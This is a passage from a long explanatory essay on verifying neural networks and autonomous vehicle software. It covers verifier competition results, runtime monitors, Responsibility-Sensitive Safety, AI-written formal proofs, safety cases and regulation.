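Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained specifically to be provably robust. One network, which sorts small photos into ten classes, including cats and dogs, labeled 83.5% of 10,000 test photos correctly. For 66.0% of the photos, the label was correct and α,β-CROWN proved that no change of up to 2/255 would alter it. Another 6.6% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell to 57.2%, and the share of photos both correctly labeled and proven robust fell to 35.5%.

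Ordinary classifiers correctly classify well over 95% of the same photos. The pet app's developer would have little reason to give up so much accuracy to protect against tampering that nobody is likely to attempt. A carmaker has more reason to worry about tampering, but could hardly accept a network that misclassified one picture in six.

The 66.0% is also a statistical estimate, although it comes from thousands of proofs. Each proof covers one test photo and slight variations of it. A new photo has no proof until someone runs the verifier on it. That can take minutes, while a car's camera takes several pictures a second.

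A simple inequality shows when a proof says something about the failure rate. If the property holds for every input in D, and a failure always means that the network has broken the property, then

failure rate in use ≤ P(input is outside D).

Suppose a network takes a few distances and speeds as inputs, and 30,000 inputs drawn at random from real use all lie inside D. By the 3/n rule, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 inputs lie outside D, and therefore that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. The evaluator doesn't need to know the right answer for any of the 30,000. The same inequality is almost useless for photos, because a new photo practically never falls within 2/255 of an old one, so nearly every input lies outside D.

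Failed proofs can be hard to interpret too. The 2025 competition included three networks that recognise traffic signs, with accuracies between 82% and 96% on German signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of 45 robustness properties and proved none. The counterexamples show that small changes can make the networks misread a sign, which an attacker might exploit, but they don't show how often rain or dirt would have the same effect.

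### Defining what a camera should recognise

For a robustness property, a person labels one image and the proof covers only images close to it, so no one has to write a formula that picks out every image of a pedestrian. Researchers have tried other ways to define larger and more realistic sets of images.

One approach is to calculate what a camera would record as it moves. The competition's MetaRoom problems use detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms, and the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100. But the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, a distance a car at 30 mph travels in less than a millionth of a second.

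Another way is to use a second network to generate the images. Researchers at Stony Brook trained one to draw the view from a car with another vehicle ahead. Its inputs are the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. They fed its images into a network that estimates the distance, so a verifier could treat the two as one network with five inputs. The property to prove is that the estimated distance stays close to the distance given to the generator.

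This property is more useful than a stable label because it compares the network's answer with the right one. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 21 of these problems and found that 12 of the properties were false.

The weakness is that the generator defines what a vehicle at 20 metres looks like. Its pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and if it never produces a trailer, or a car at dusk, the proof doesn't cover them. Engineers would have to test how closely its pictures match real ones, which brings back the uncertainty they hoped to remove. Using a generator still seems a better direction than proving robustness to ever larger changes in brightness, because a generator can represent the changes that happen on real roads.

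Verifiers have also begun to handle object detection, in which a network locates objects as well as naming them. One problem set uses a much reduced version of YOLO, a popular detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The verifier must prove that after any small change to the image, at least one of the boxes the detector draws still identifies the same object. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved this for 61 of the 72 problems. The proofs apply only to objects the detector found in the original image, so they don't cover a pedestrian it missed.

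### When the verifier is wrong

A bug in a verifier can make it report a false property as proved. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team contributed 50 problems in which it had hidden counterexamples, so every property was false. NeuralSAT reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, reported 18.

The organisers had trouble deciding whether to count these false proofs as errors, so they scored the competition twice. The strict criterion required a counterexample to break the property exactly when they ran the network on their own computer. The other allowed a discrepancy of up to one in a million. NeuralSAT and CORA received credit for the false proofs under the strict criterion, but allowing the discrepancy added 12 errors to NeuralSAT's count and 18 to CORA's.

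A program can break a property that was proved in exact arithmetic, because computers round numbers. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a program would break the rule that this sum never exceeds 0.3, even though a proof of the rule in exact arithmetic would be correct. The effect of rounding can also depend on the order of the calculations. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could break a property on one computer and not on another.

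As a compromise for 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software and let a counterexample overrule another tool's proof only if it broke the property exactly. Counterexamples that came within 0.0001 of breaking it still earned points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the computation.

For a safety-critical network, an engineer can prove a stricter property than necessary. If the output must stay below 1.5, proving that it stays below 1.49 leaves room for ordinary rounding errors. Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, can include rounding in their bounds. Such a margin may not protect against a network designed to exploit rounding, like the one Szász and colleagues built.

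SobolBox, another competitor, samples inputs, looks for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as true if none of the outputs it found violate it. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, with the tolerance applied, the organisers counted 437 of SobolBox's answers as wrong. Whether a verifier's "true" amounts to a proof therefore depends on the kind of tool that produced it.

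Running a second verifier is a sensible precaution, but the two may share a fault. SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN, for instance, use the same software library to calculate bounds. A stronger safeguard is to have the verifier output its proof so that a much simpler program can check every step. The organisers hope to require this eventually.

### Proofs about a network in control

Engineers usually care about what a car or aircraft does over several seconds. A closed-loop proof covers a network's decisions and their physical effects, which affect its next inputs, so the proof needs equations for the vehicle as well as the network.

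Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe an annual comparison of tools for such proofs, which in 2026 covered four tools and 12 problems. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car with adaptive cruise control. The car ahead begins to brake, and the tool has to prove that the gap stays above a safe distance for five seconds:

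gap ≥ 10 + 1.4 × (own speed),

with distances in metres and speeds in metres per second. At the start, the gap is between 79 and 100 metres, the following car's speed is between 30 and 30.2, and the leading car's is between 32 and 32.2. The network issues a new command every tenth of a second, so the tool works through 50 steps. In each step it does the following:

1. It bounds the commands the network could give for any state in the current set, where a state consists of both cars' positions, speeds and accelerations.
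2. It uses the equations of motion to calculate a new set that contains every state the cars could reach in the next tenth of a second.
3. It checks that the gap is large enough throughout.

If every step passes the check, the cars keep their distance for every starting point in the set. But each new set has to be slightly too large to guarantee that it includes everything, and the excess builds up. If each step made the set 5% wider than necessary, it would be more than 11 times too wide after 50 steps. The tool might then warn of a collision that could never happen.

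The starting set is also narrow. Engineers would need 40,000 such proofs to cover all speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second for both cars in ranges 0.2 metres per second wide, and more if they varied anything else. The car ahead brakes at about 2 metres per second squared in the proof, but a real driver in an emergency can brake about four times as hard. The network also receives the true gap and speeds, whereas a real car has to rely on its sensors.

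Another of the problems addresses the gap in the ACAS Xu proofs. In VerticalCAS, a related system, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, with new advice every second. The property to prove is that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is much closer to what passengers care about than a rule about a single piece of advice. The proof has to cover each of several accelerations the pilot could respond with, which adds cases.

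For some small systems, engineers can prove safety without a time limit. They look for a function V of the system's state, called a Lyapunov function, that decreases at every step:

V(next state) < V(current state)

for every state in a region around the target. If the region consists of the states with V below some value, the system can't leave it, and under mild further conditions it settles at the target. Researchers applied this to a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions. In both 2025 and 2026, α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in this set, proving 68 of them. Each covers a ring of states around the target, so a single counterexample leaves a gap in the guarantee. The networks had only 275 parameters, and one part was an approximation of how the drone flies, so the proofs don't automatically apply to a real drone.

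### Aviation's attempts to use such proofs

Aviation authorities want evidence that software does what its requirements state and nothing else. Reviewers can't trace a neural network's weights to requirements, but a proof that covers every input in a range could supply some of that evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace published a joint report on this use of formal methods in 2023.

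Collins Aerospace also contributed a realistic example to the competition. Its networks estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last, based on sensor readings taken during flight. Maintenance crews could use the estimates to decide when to replace parts. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate changes little when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%.
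- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift steadily, for instance towards more wear.
- **If-then rules:** when the readings are in certain ranges, the estimate is in a stated range.

Engineers can write down these properties because each reading has a physical meaning. Six verifiers solved all 62 problems in 2025, proving 39 properties and finding counterexamples to 23. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, so existing tools seem able to check properties like these.

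Proving these properties would still leave most of the certification work to be done. The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near particular recorded readings. A network could satisfy all three kinds of property and still overestimate the life of every bearing by 10%, so engineers would have to compare its estimates with how long real parts last. ACAS Xu is a more favourable case because its networks are supposed to reproduce the advice in the original table.

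Camera-based systems in aircraft face the same problem as those in cars. The 2025 competition included a larger Collins Aerospace network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Two verifiers managed to analyse it and found counterexamples to all six properties.

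## Proving the software and driving rules around the network

Nobody can prove that a camera network recognises every pedestrian. But the network's output reaches the brakes and steering through other software, and engineers can make some of that software simple enough to verify. They can then prove that certain mistakes by the network won't cause a crash.

### A simple controller that can take over

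A runtime monitor is a simple component that checks another component's output during operation and can override it. In a common design called Simplex, the monitor switches between a controller that performs well but is too complex to verify, perhaps because it contains a neural network, and a simple, cautious controller that has been verified. The complex controller drives as long as the simple one could still take over safely.

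The simple controller's recovery region is the set of positions and speeds from which it can always keep the car safe. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s approaches a stationary truck, and the simple controller brakes at 4 m/s². The car needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. Suppose also that the monitor checks ten times a second, and that the complex controller could accelerate at 2 m/s² between checks. The car would then travel 2 metres before the next check, and its stopping distance would grow to 51 metres, so the monitor has to switch to the simple controller once the gap falls below about 53 metres.

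To prove that the car never hits the truck, engineers have to show that the complex controller can't take the car out of the recovery region between checks, and that the simple controller can stop the car in time from anywhere inside that region. The proof holds whatever commands the network gives.

*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. A complex controller flies the aircraft, while a second one, based on the control rules of the older 747, keeps it within the limits of that simpler design.

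For a self-driving car, the hard part is usually detecting other vehicles. A Simplex monitor takes the positions of those vehicles as given, so if the network misses a truck, the monitor calculates as if the truck weren't there. Engineers could give the monitor its own perception system, but Jackson and colleagues argue that it would then have to meet three conflicting demands: it must be simple enough to verify, intervene only when there is real danger, and prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions.

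A monitor that never lets the car move is easy to verify and prevents every collision the car could cause, but it is useless. Automatic emergency braking, which many cars already have, rarely gets in the way but may brake too late to avoid a crash. A monitor that used the car's full perception system could interfere less and prevent more crashes, but it would be too complex to verify.

### Evidence that a small program can check

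Jackson and colleagues propose a design called Certified Control, which relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. The complex system must send the monitor a certificate containing its proposed action and the sensor readings that show the action is safe. The monitor checks this evidence and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate.

Their main example is driving in snow with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Snowflakes reflect some of the pulses, so a simple monitor would either stop for snow or ignore small obstacles. In Certified Control, the complex system decides which readings come from snowflakes and leaves them out of the certificate. The monitor then makes three checks on the readings that remain:

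- **Distance:** every reading comes from at least as far away as the car needs to stop.
- **Spread:** the readings reach across the whole lane, from bottom to top.
- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring readings are below a set size.

If an obstacle is wider and taller than the largest gaps, at least one reading must come from its surface, and that reading will fail the distance check. If the complex system mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes the branch's readings, the resulting hole makes the certificate fail the density check.

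Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti and rejected certificates that left out the cables. The monitor had 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the software that prepared the certificates, including its libraries.

The researchers proved by hand that the 32 lines carry out the checks correctly. They also used an automated solver to confirm, for fewer than 100 points on a line, that no sufficiently long stretch of the line could fall between the points. But their argument contains a small mistake. If the rows of readings are 30 cm apart and each reading may be up to 5 cm above or below its row, their argument implies that the monitor will catch any wide enough obstacle taller than 35 cm. But if one row's readings are 5 cm too high and those in the row below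 are 5 cm too low, the gap is 40 cm, and an obstacle 37 cm tall could fit inside it. Counting the 5 cm twice would fix this. The solver could not have caught the mistake because it checked only single lines of points, and the researchers made the step to real obstacles by hand.

The design has other limits. The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it may miss a tall, thin pole. It still relies on the lidar's readings, which the sensor would have to sign digitally so that the complex system couldn't alter them. The model car's sensor didn't do this. A fault in the complex system can also stop the car on a clear road, which may be dangerous on a motorway. Finally, the approach assumes that the complex system can supply evidence for its decisions, and a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may be unable to do so.

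### A safe distance behind another car

A clear lane isn't enough if the car ahead is moving and might brake. The best-known attempt to turn safe driving among other vehicles into mathematics is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its rule for following another car in the same lane is to keep a gap of at least

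d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- d, the smallest safe gap between the cars
- v and u, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the time the rear car takes to respond
- a, the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time
- b, the least that the rear car will brake afterwards
- B, the hardest that the front car might brake.

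Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before it brakes at 4 m/s². The front car might brake at 8 m/s².

1. While responding, the rear car travels 20 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.5² / 2 = 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s.
2. It then needs 21² / (2 × 4) = 55.1 metres to stop.
3. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The safe gap is 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres.

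At 20 m/s this is close to the familiar two-second rule. But the answer depends heavily on what engineers assume about the brakes.

| Hardest braking by the front car (m/s²) | Least braking by the rear car (m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 40.4 m |
| 10 | 4 | 45.4 m |
| 8 | 3 | 58.8 m |
| 8 | 8 | 12.8 m |

If the rear car keeps a gap of 40.4 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the rear car could hit it at about 6 m/s. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption about the front car's braking would be false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car can't determine how hard the front car can brake, and suggest that regulators choose the values to assume.

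The proof that a car following the rule never hits the one in front uses induction. The car starts at a safe distance. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car must brake at b or more once its response time is over. The formula guarantees that this prevents a collision, so the car either regains a safe gap or stops. Either way it is safe again, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks. As long as the gap is safe, the car can drive as it likes. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in verifying RSS, treats the rule as an envelope of this kind around the car's behaviour. A runtime monitor can therefore use the rule to determine when to intervene.

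### What the rule promises

RSS has similar rules for lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. Together they are meant to ensure that the car never causes a crash. If all road users followed them, and the assumptions about braking and speed held, there would be no collisions.

Real drivers don't follow these rules, and no rule can protect a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway from the cars around it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore define when a car is responsible for a crash, instead of promising zero crashes. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible. Near parked cars, it may assume that a hidden child won't run out faster than a set speed. These assumptions are hard to avoid, since a car that allowed for every hidden child could barely move. But pedestrian deaths in crashes for which the car isn't responsible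 still count towards the death rate, and the proof doesn't establish how often such crashes will occur.

The formula also misses some collisions because it compares only where the two cars end up, as Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², with the other numbers as before. The formula then gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car closes in by nearly 1.9 metres before its better brakes take effect, so with a smaller gap it would hit the front car while both were still moving. The original proof assumes that the front car might brake harder than the rear one, but the formula doesn't include this condition. Koopman and colleagues add a term to cover the missing case.

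### Errors in what the car sees

The rule takes its inputs from the car's perception system, so perception errors affect its output. If the car overestimates the front car's speed by 1 m/s in the first example, it will calculate a safe gap of 37.8 metres, which is 2.6 metres too short. Engineers can add a margin to allow for small errors like this, but a margin doesn't help if the network fails to detect the front car, because the rule is then never applied to it. Similarly, a rule that a car must stay behind a stopped school bus would work only if the car recognised the bus.

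Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want to handle missed objects with separate sensing systems. They aim for at most one death per billion hours and say that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving are enough to check the sensing. The arithmetic is plausible if the systems fail independently. If each of two systems dangerously missed an object once in 30,000 hours, both would do so in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, confirming each system's rate would take about 90,000 hours without a miss. But this reasoning is open to Butler and Finelli's objection that independence is itself a claim about extremely rare events. Heavy snow, for instance, can affect a camera and a lidar at once.

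### The cost of driving cautiously

Engineers can make the assumptions safer by planning for the worst case, but the car then leaves an intolerably large gap on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues calculate gaps for two cars travelling at 25 m/s, with braking measured in g (9.8 m/s²). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at up to 1 g, the safe gap is about 40 metres. If the rear car might be on ice and able to brake at only 0.05 g, while the front car could stop almost instantly, the gap is 727 metres.

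Even moderately cautious gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 m/s with 40.4-metre gaps carries at most about 1,590 cars an hour, compared with 2,880 at the one-second gaps many drivers leave. Human drivers would also tend to move into the longer gaps, and the self-driving car would have to slow down each time to restore its distance.

Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operating conditions into small regions, such as dry, flat highway at 54 to 56 mph, and proving a safe gap for each. The car would then use long gaps only where it might need them. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car recognises its region correctly, for example whether it detects ice on the bridge ahead. Engineers would have to estimate how reliably it does this by testing.

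There is little evidence from vehicles on the road. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Intel and its subsidiary Mobileye were using RSS in their test fleet, but gave no crash figures. Intel paid for their analysis and employed one of them. Someone would have to compare similar cars with and without RSS to find out how many crashes the rules prevent and how much they slow traffic.

### What it cost to prove a program correct

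A verified monitor also needs verified software to run on, because a fault in the operating system could stop the monitor from acting. The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that proving the kernel's 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines per line of code. Jackson and colleagues put the effort at 25 to 30 person-years.

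Even the lower figure works out to about two lines of verified code per person per working day. At that rate, the 2,162 lines that prepare certificates in the model car would take five person-years to verify, and the 32-line monitor would take about a month. Proof on this scale made sense almost only for small, critical components that rarely changed.

### Proofs written by AI

AI models now write most of the proof in some projects. They don't have to be trustworthy, because a small program called a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model produces nonsense, since the checker will reject it and the model can try again.

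Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration. Anthropic and the company Theorem had the AI model Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The work started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Anthropic restated the expected results of these tests as claims about every possible input, and Claude wrote the proofs.

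EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check in any of 239 test programs. The work took a few weeks. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

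Proof is especially useful for security because attackers choose their inputs. A failure rate of one in a trillion random inputs offers little protection if an attacker can find an input that fails and send it repeatedly.

The proofs cover only the parts of each library that the test programs use, running one task at a time on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They generally show that a program doesn't crash, not that its answers are correct. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. Other teams are extending this kind of proof to more machines. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof covering a complete Linux program on the x86 processors common in PCs and servers.

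The teaching kernel xv6, with 6,657 lines of code, is a closer comparison with seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified it with AI agents in 102 days, including the time to build their method. If both researchers worked full time, that is about 0.6 person-years, and roughly a twenty-fifth of the labour per line of code that seL4 took. The proof is far longer than seL4's, at about 240 lines per line of code, but nobody has to read it. The two proofs cover different properties, so the labour comparison is only a rough guide.

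Kaashoek and Zeldovich still designed the overall plan and many of the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the standard mathematical model of the RISC-V processor. If the bug in the model had gone unnoticed, a proof could have been valid for the model but wrong for the real chip.

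Their main theorem restricts what the computer may output but doesn't guarantee that it will output anything. This hardly matters for a text command, because anyone can run the computer and see that it responds. But a monitor for a car's brakes could fail to send the right command in time even if it never sends a wrong one, so engineers would need a separate proof of its timing.

### Deciding what to prove

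As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding and stating what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this is now the bottleneck. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports the same problem in practice. Its engineers spent most of their time making Claude's definitions clear enough for people to check, because a proof checker can't verify that a definition means what its author intended.

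*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a fuzz test that ran a verified program 105 million times and found no memory errors in the program's own code. The test did find two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the supporting software that the program needs to run. Users would have been exposed to both bugs even though the proofs worked as intended.

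### When a cheaper proof is worth buying

The expected-loss rule gives a sense of how much the lower cost matters. Suppose a car company has braking software the size of seL4, and releasing it with a serious fault would cost $50 million. A proof has a 90% chance of exposing such a fault, so it is worth buying if

probability of a fault × 0.9 × $50 million > cost of the proof.

At $200,000 per person-year, 20 person-years of work cost $4 million, so the proof is worth the money only if the probability of a fault is above about 9%. At a twenty-fifth of that cost, or $160,000, the threshold falls to about 0.4%. Computing costs would raise the lower threshold, but a careful company could easily have that much doubt about its braking software.

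Making proofs easier to produce should also help with software updates. A proof about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one, but if AI agents can repair it in days, a company could require a valid proof before every release. Road testing can't keep pace with frequent releases, because each new version needs more miles.

The saving does much less for the car's camera network, because engineers still can't specify what it should recognise.

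For ordinary software, however, proof may be worthwhile even when the stakes are low. The pet app has to decode photos from strangers, and a malicious file could exploit a bug in the decoder. The app's developer would never pay for a proof, but thousands of apps may use the same decoding library. Once someone has verified it, all of them can use it at no extra cost. The proof would have to cover the processors in their users' phones, though, and those are rarely RISC-V.

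## Combining the evidence in a decision to release

A company deciding whether to release a driverless car may have proofs about the braking software, miss rates for the cameras, simulated crash rates and thousands of pages of engineering reports. Nobody can average these into a single score, so companies organise them in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument starts with that claim, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and gives evidence for each.

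### A small safety case for a robotaxi

Suppose a company wants to run 100 driverless taxis in one city, on streets with speed limits up to 35 mph, at any hour but not in snow. Its top claim is that the taxis will have fewer injury crashes per mile than sober drivers in recent cars on the same streets, and will not raise the risk to pedestrians.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
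|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The taxi drives only in approved conditions | Proof that the route planner stays on the approved map; counted trials of snow detection | The map is up to date | A taxi keeps driving in snow |
| 2. It detects the road users it must avoid | Benchmark scores to reject weak networks; counted trials on new drives | The test drives are typical of the city | It misses wheelchair users far more often than other people |
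| 3. It brakes in time for whatever it detects | Proof about a runtime monitor; engineering review of brakes and tyres | Other drivers brake no harder than the proof allows for | Recordings show harder braking |
| 4. Its injury-crash rate is below the human rate | Simulation corrected with real drives; counted miles with a safety driver aboard | Simulated traffic behaves like real traffic | Track tests produce crashes that the simulator did not |
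| 5. It obeys rules that protect particular people, such as stopping for school buses | Counted trials, per encounter | The trials include cases that involve remote staff | Taxis pass more stopped buses than the target allows |
| 6. After a crash, it does no further harm | Proof that it stays still until a person releases it; engineering review; drills for remote staff | The taxi notices the crash | A taxi moves off with someone underneath |

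Safety engineers call the findings in the last column defeaters. The company should write them down before testing starts, for the same reason it should set thresholds in advance.

Sub-claims 2 and 3 show how a test and a proof can support one conclusion. Suppose the monitor provably avoids hitting anything the taxi detects, as long as the brakes work and other road users stay within the proof's assumptions. Then, with working brakes, any crash that the monitor should have prevented involves a missed road user or a broken assumption, so

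rate of preventable crashes ≤ rate of dangerous misses + rate of broken assumptions.

Evaluators can estimate both rates on the right from recordings made with human drivers, provided the taxi would meet similar situations. This means the test doesn't expose pedestrians to risk from the software.

Suppose the taxi has to react to another road user about once a mile, and 3 million recorded encounters contain no dangerous misses and no broken assumptions. By the 3/n rule, the rates of dangerous misses and broken assumptions are each below 1 per million miles with 95% confidence, so their total is below 2 per million. But each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so confidence in the total may be only 90%. To claim a total below 1 per million with 95% confidence, the company would need about 7.4 million encounters with neither problem.

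The company should release the taxis only if every sub-claim meets its target, however low the overall crash rate.

### What UL 4600 requires

The best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL published in 2020 and revised in 2023. A company that follows it writes a safety case for the whole product, including maintenance and remote staff as well as the driving software.

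UL 4600 provides long lists of hazards and common mistakes for the safety case to address, but it doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a road test. Some items are compulsory, while a company can leave out others if it explains why they don't apply. The company must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show that a claim is false, and keep tracking them after release. For sub-claim 2, one indicator might be how often a taxi detects a pedestrian too late to brake gently. Someone independent of the people who wrote the safety case must also assess it.

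The standard protects well against omissions but less well against targets that are too lenient, because the company chooses its own targets and has to justify them.

### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo's *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail the twelve criteria that the company applies to each candidate release. The car industry's standards define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk".

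| Criterion | How Waymo judges it |
|---|---|
| System safety | Engineers list hazards, estimate their likelihood and worst plausible harm, and check that the serious ones have working fixes |
| Cybersecurity | Reviewers weigh how feasible an attack is against the harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Each requirement has a measurable test, and engineers assess the risk of any that lack a pass |
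| Collision avoidance | The car's results in conflicts that others start, compared with a model such as an attentive, unimpaired driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles at each level of severity, compared with an adjusted human rate |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, breakdowns in service and slow driving, compared with targets |
| Rules of the road | Minimum scores in test scenarios, and rates per mile or per encounter for priority rules |
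| Vulnerable road users | A qualitative review of results involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations that could injure people badly, and how often engineers still discover new ones |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each reported bug, assuming the worst plausible harm |
| Risk management | Whether every remaining risk above "very low" has been through review and is on schedule for a fix |
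| Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars in service for new dangers and can suspend the service |

Several of these criteria concern whether people have finished a process rather than how well the car drives. None of them requires a formal proof. Waymo's *A Blueprint for AV Safety* (2023) also divides hazards into architectural, behavioural and operational. The last group includes mistakes by remote staff, like the one that led to a car passing a school bus on 12 January 2026.

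Three groups of Waymo staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and reports the results for the new release. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and recommends a decision. A Safety Board approves the targets beforehand and later approves the release.

The board also decides how to release the software. It can rule out driving in dense fog, install the new version on a few cars first, cap the fleet's mileage, or allow more miles in cities Waymo knows better. These limits let the board approve a release while some uncertainty remains, as a staged launch does for the pet app's developer.

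Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets. They write that no criterion formally takes priority over the others, and that one failing indicator seldom blocks a release by itself, although single events have done so in the past. This flexibility is sensible when indicators are noisy, but it means outsiders cannot tell what result would have stopped a release, which is a serious gap in a published argument for safety.

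Waymo released the faulty software behind the school bus passes about three months after the paper, and the criterion on rules of the road should have covered stopping for buses. The published criteria don't make clear whether the tests left out this situation or the results were within the target.

### Why the crash record comes afterwards

Waymo says that it judges readiness through its safety case, and it calls its public crash data "retrospective validation". The board has to approve new software before the software has carried any passengers without a driver, so it relies on predictions from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. The crash data come from versions that the board has already approved. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the role of these data as confirming that the predictions come true.

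This is a fair description of what crash data can do. A long, good record also makes it more plausible that Waymo's methods work, so it is some evidence in favor of the next release. But a low crash rate alone doesn't validate a prediction. Waymo would have a much stronger case if it published its predicted crash rate for each release in advance, so that outsiders could compare it with the actual rate.

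### Who checks before the car is on the road

In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment, and regulators don't approve cars before sale. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to drop the requirement for a brake pedal or hand control in vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the required distance, but NHTSA treats whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question. No federal standard covered that question in mid-2026, although a bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require NHTSA to write rules on it.

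If a vehicle breaks an existing standard, for instance because it has no steering wheel, the company can apply for an exemption. To grant one, NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe as one that complies. Bode (2026) reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained an exemption in the summer of 2026, and that NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab without going through this process. For most other cars, NHTSA's main tools are compulsory crash reports, investigations and recalls, all of which come after release.

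States fill part of the gap. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and in what conditions a company may run driverless cars, and the utilities commission decides whether it may charge for rides. For example, the DMV approved new operating conditions for Waymo on 21 November 2025, and Waymo then filed them with the commission. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that Texas will require licences and emergency response plans, after robotaxis blocked first responders.

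Britain is setting up a stricter system under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024. In addition to the usual approval of the vehicle type, the government must authorise a vehicle to drive itself, and may do so only if the vehicle can drive safely and legally. A named company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and withholding safety information from regulators can be a crime. In 2025 the government planned to start the full scheme in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot taxi services from spring 2026. The detailed rules on evidence were left for later regulations.

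The United Nations vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains what the draft asked manufacturers to provide:

- a safety case for the stated operating conditions
- a safety management system, with regular independent audits
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, including evidence that the simulator is credible
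- a way to monitor cars in service and report safety problems
- a recorder for safety-related data.

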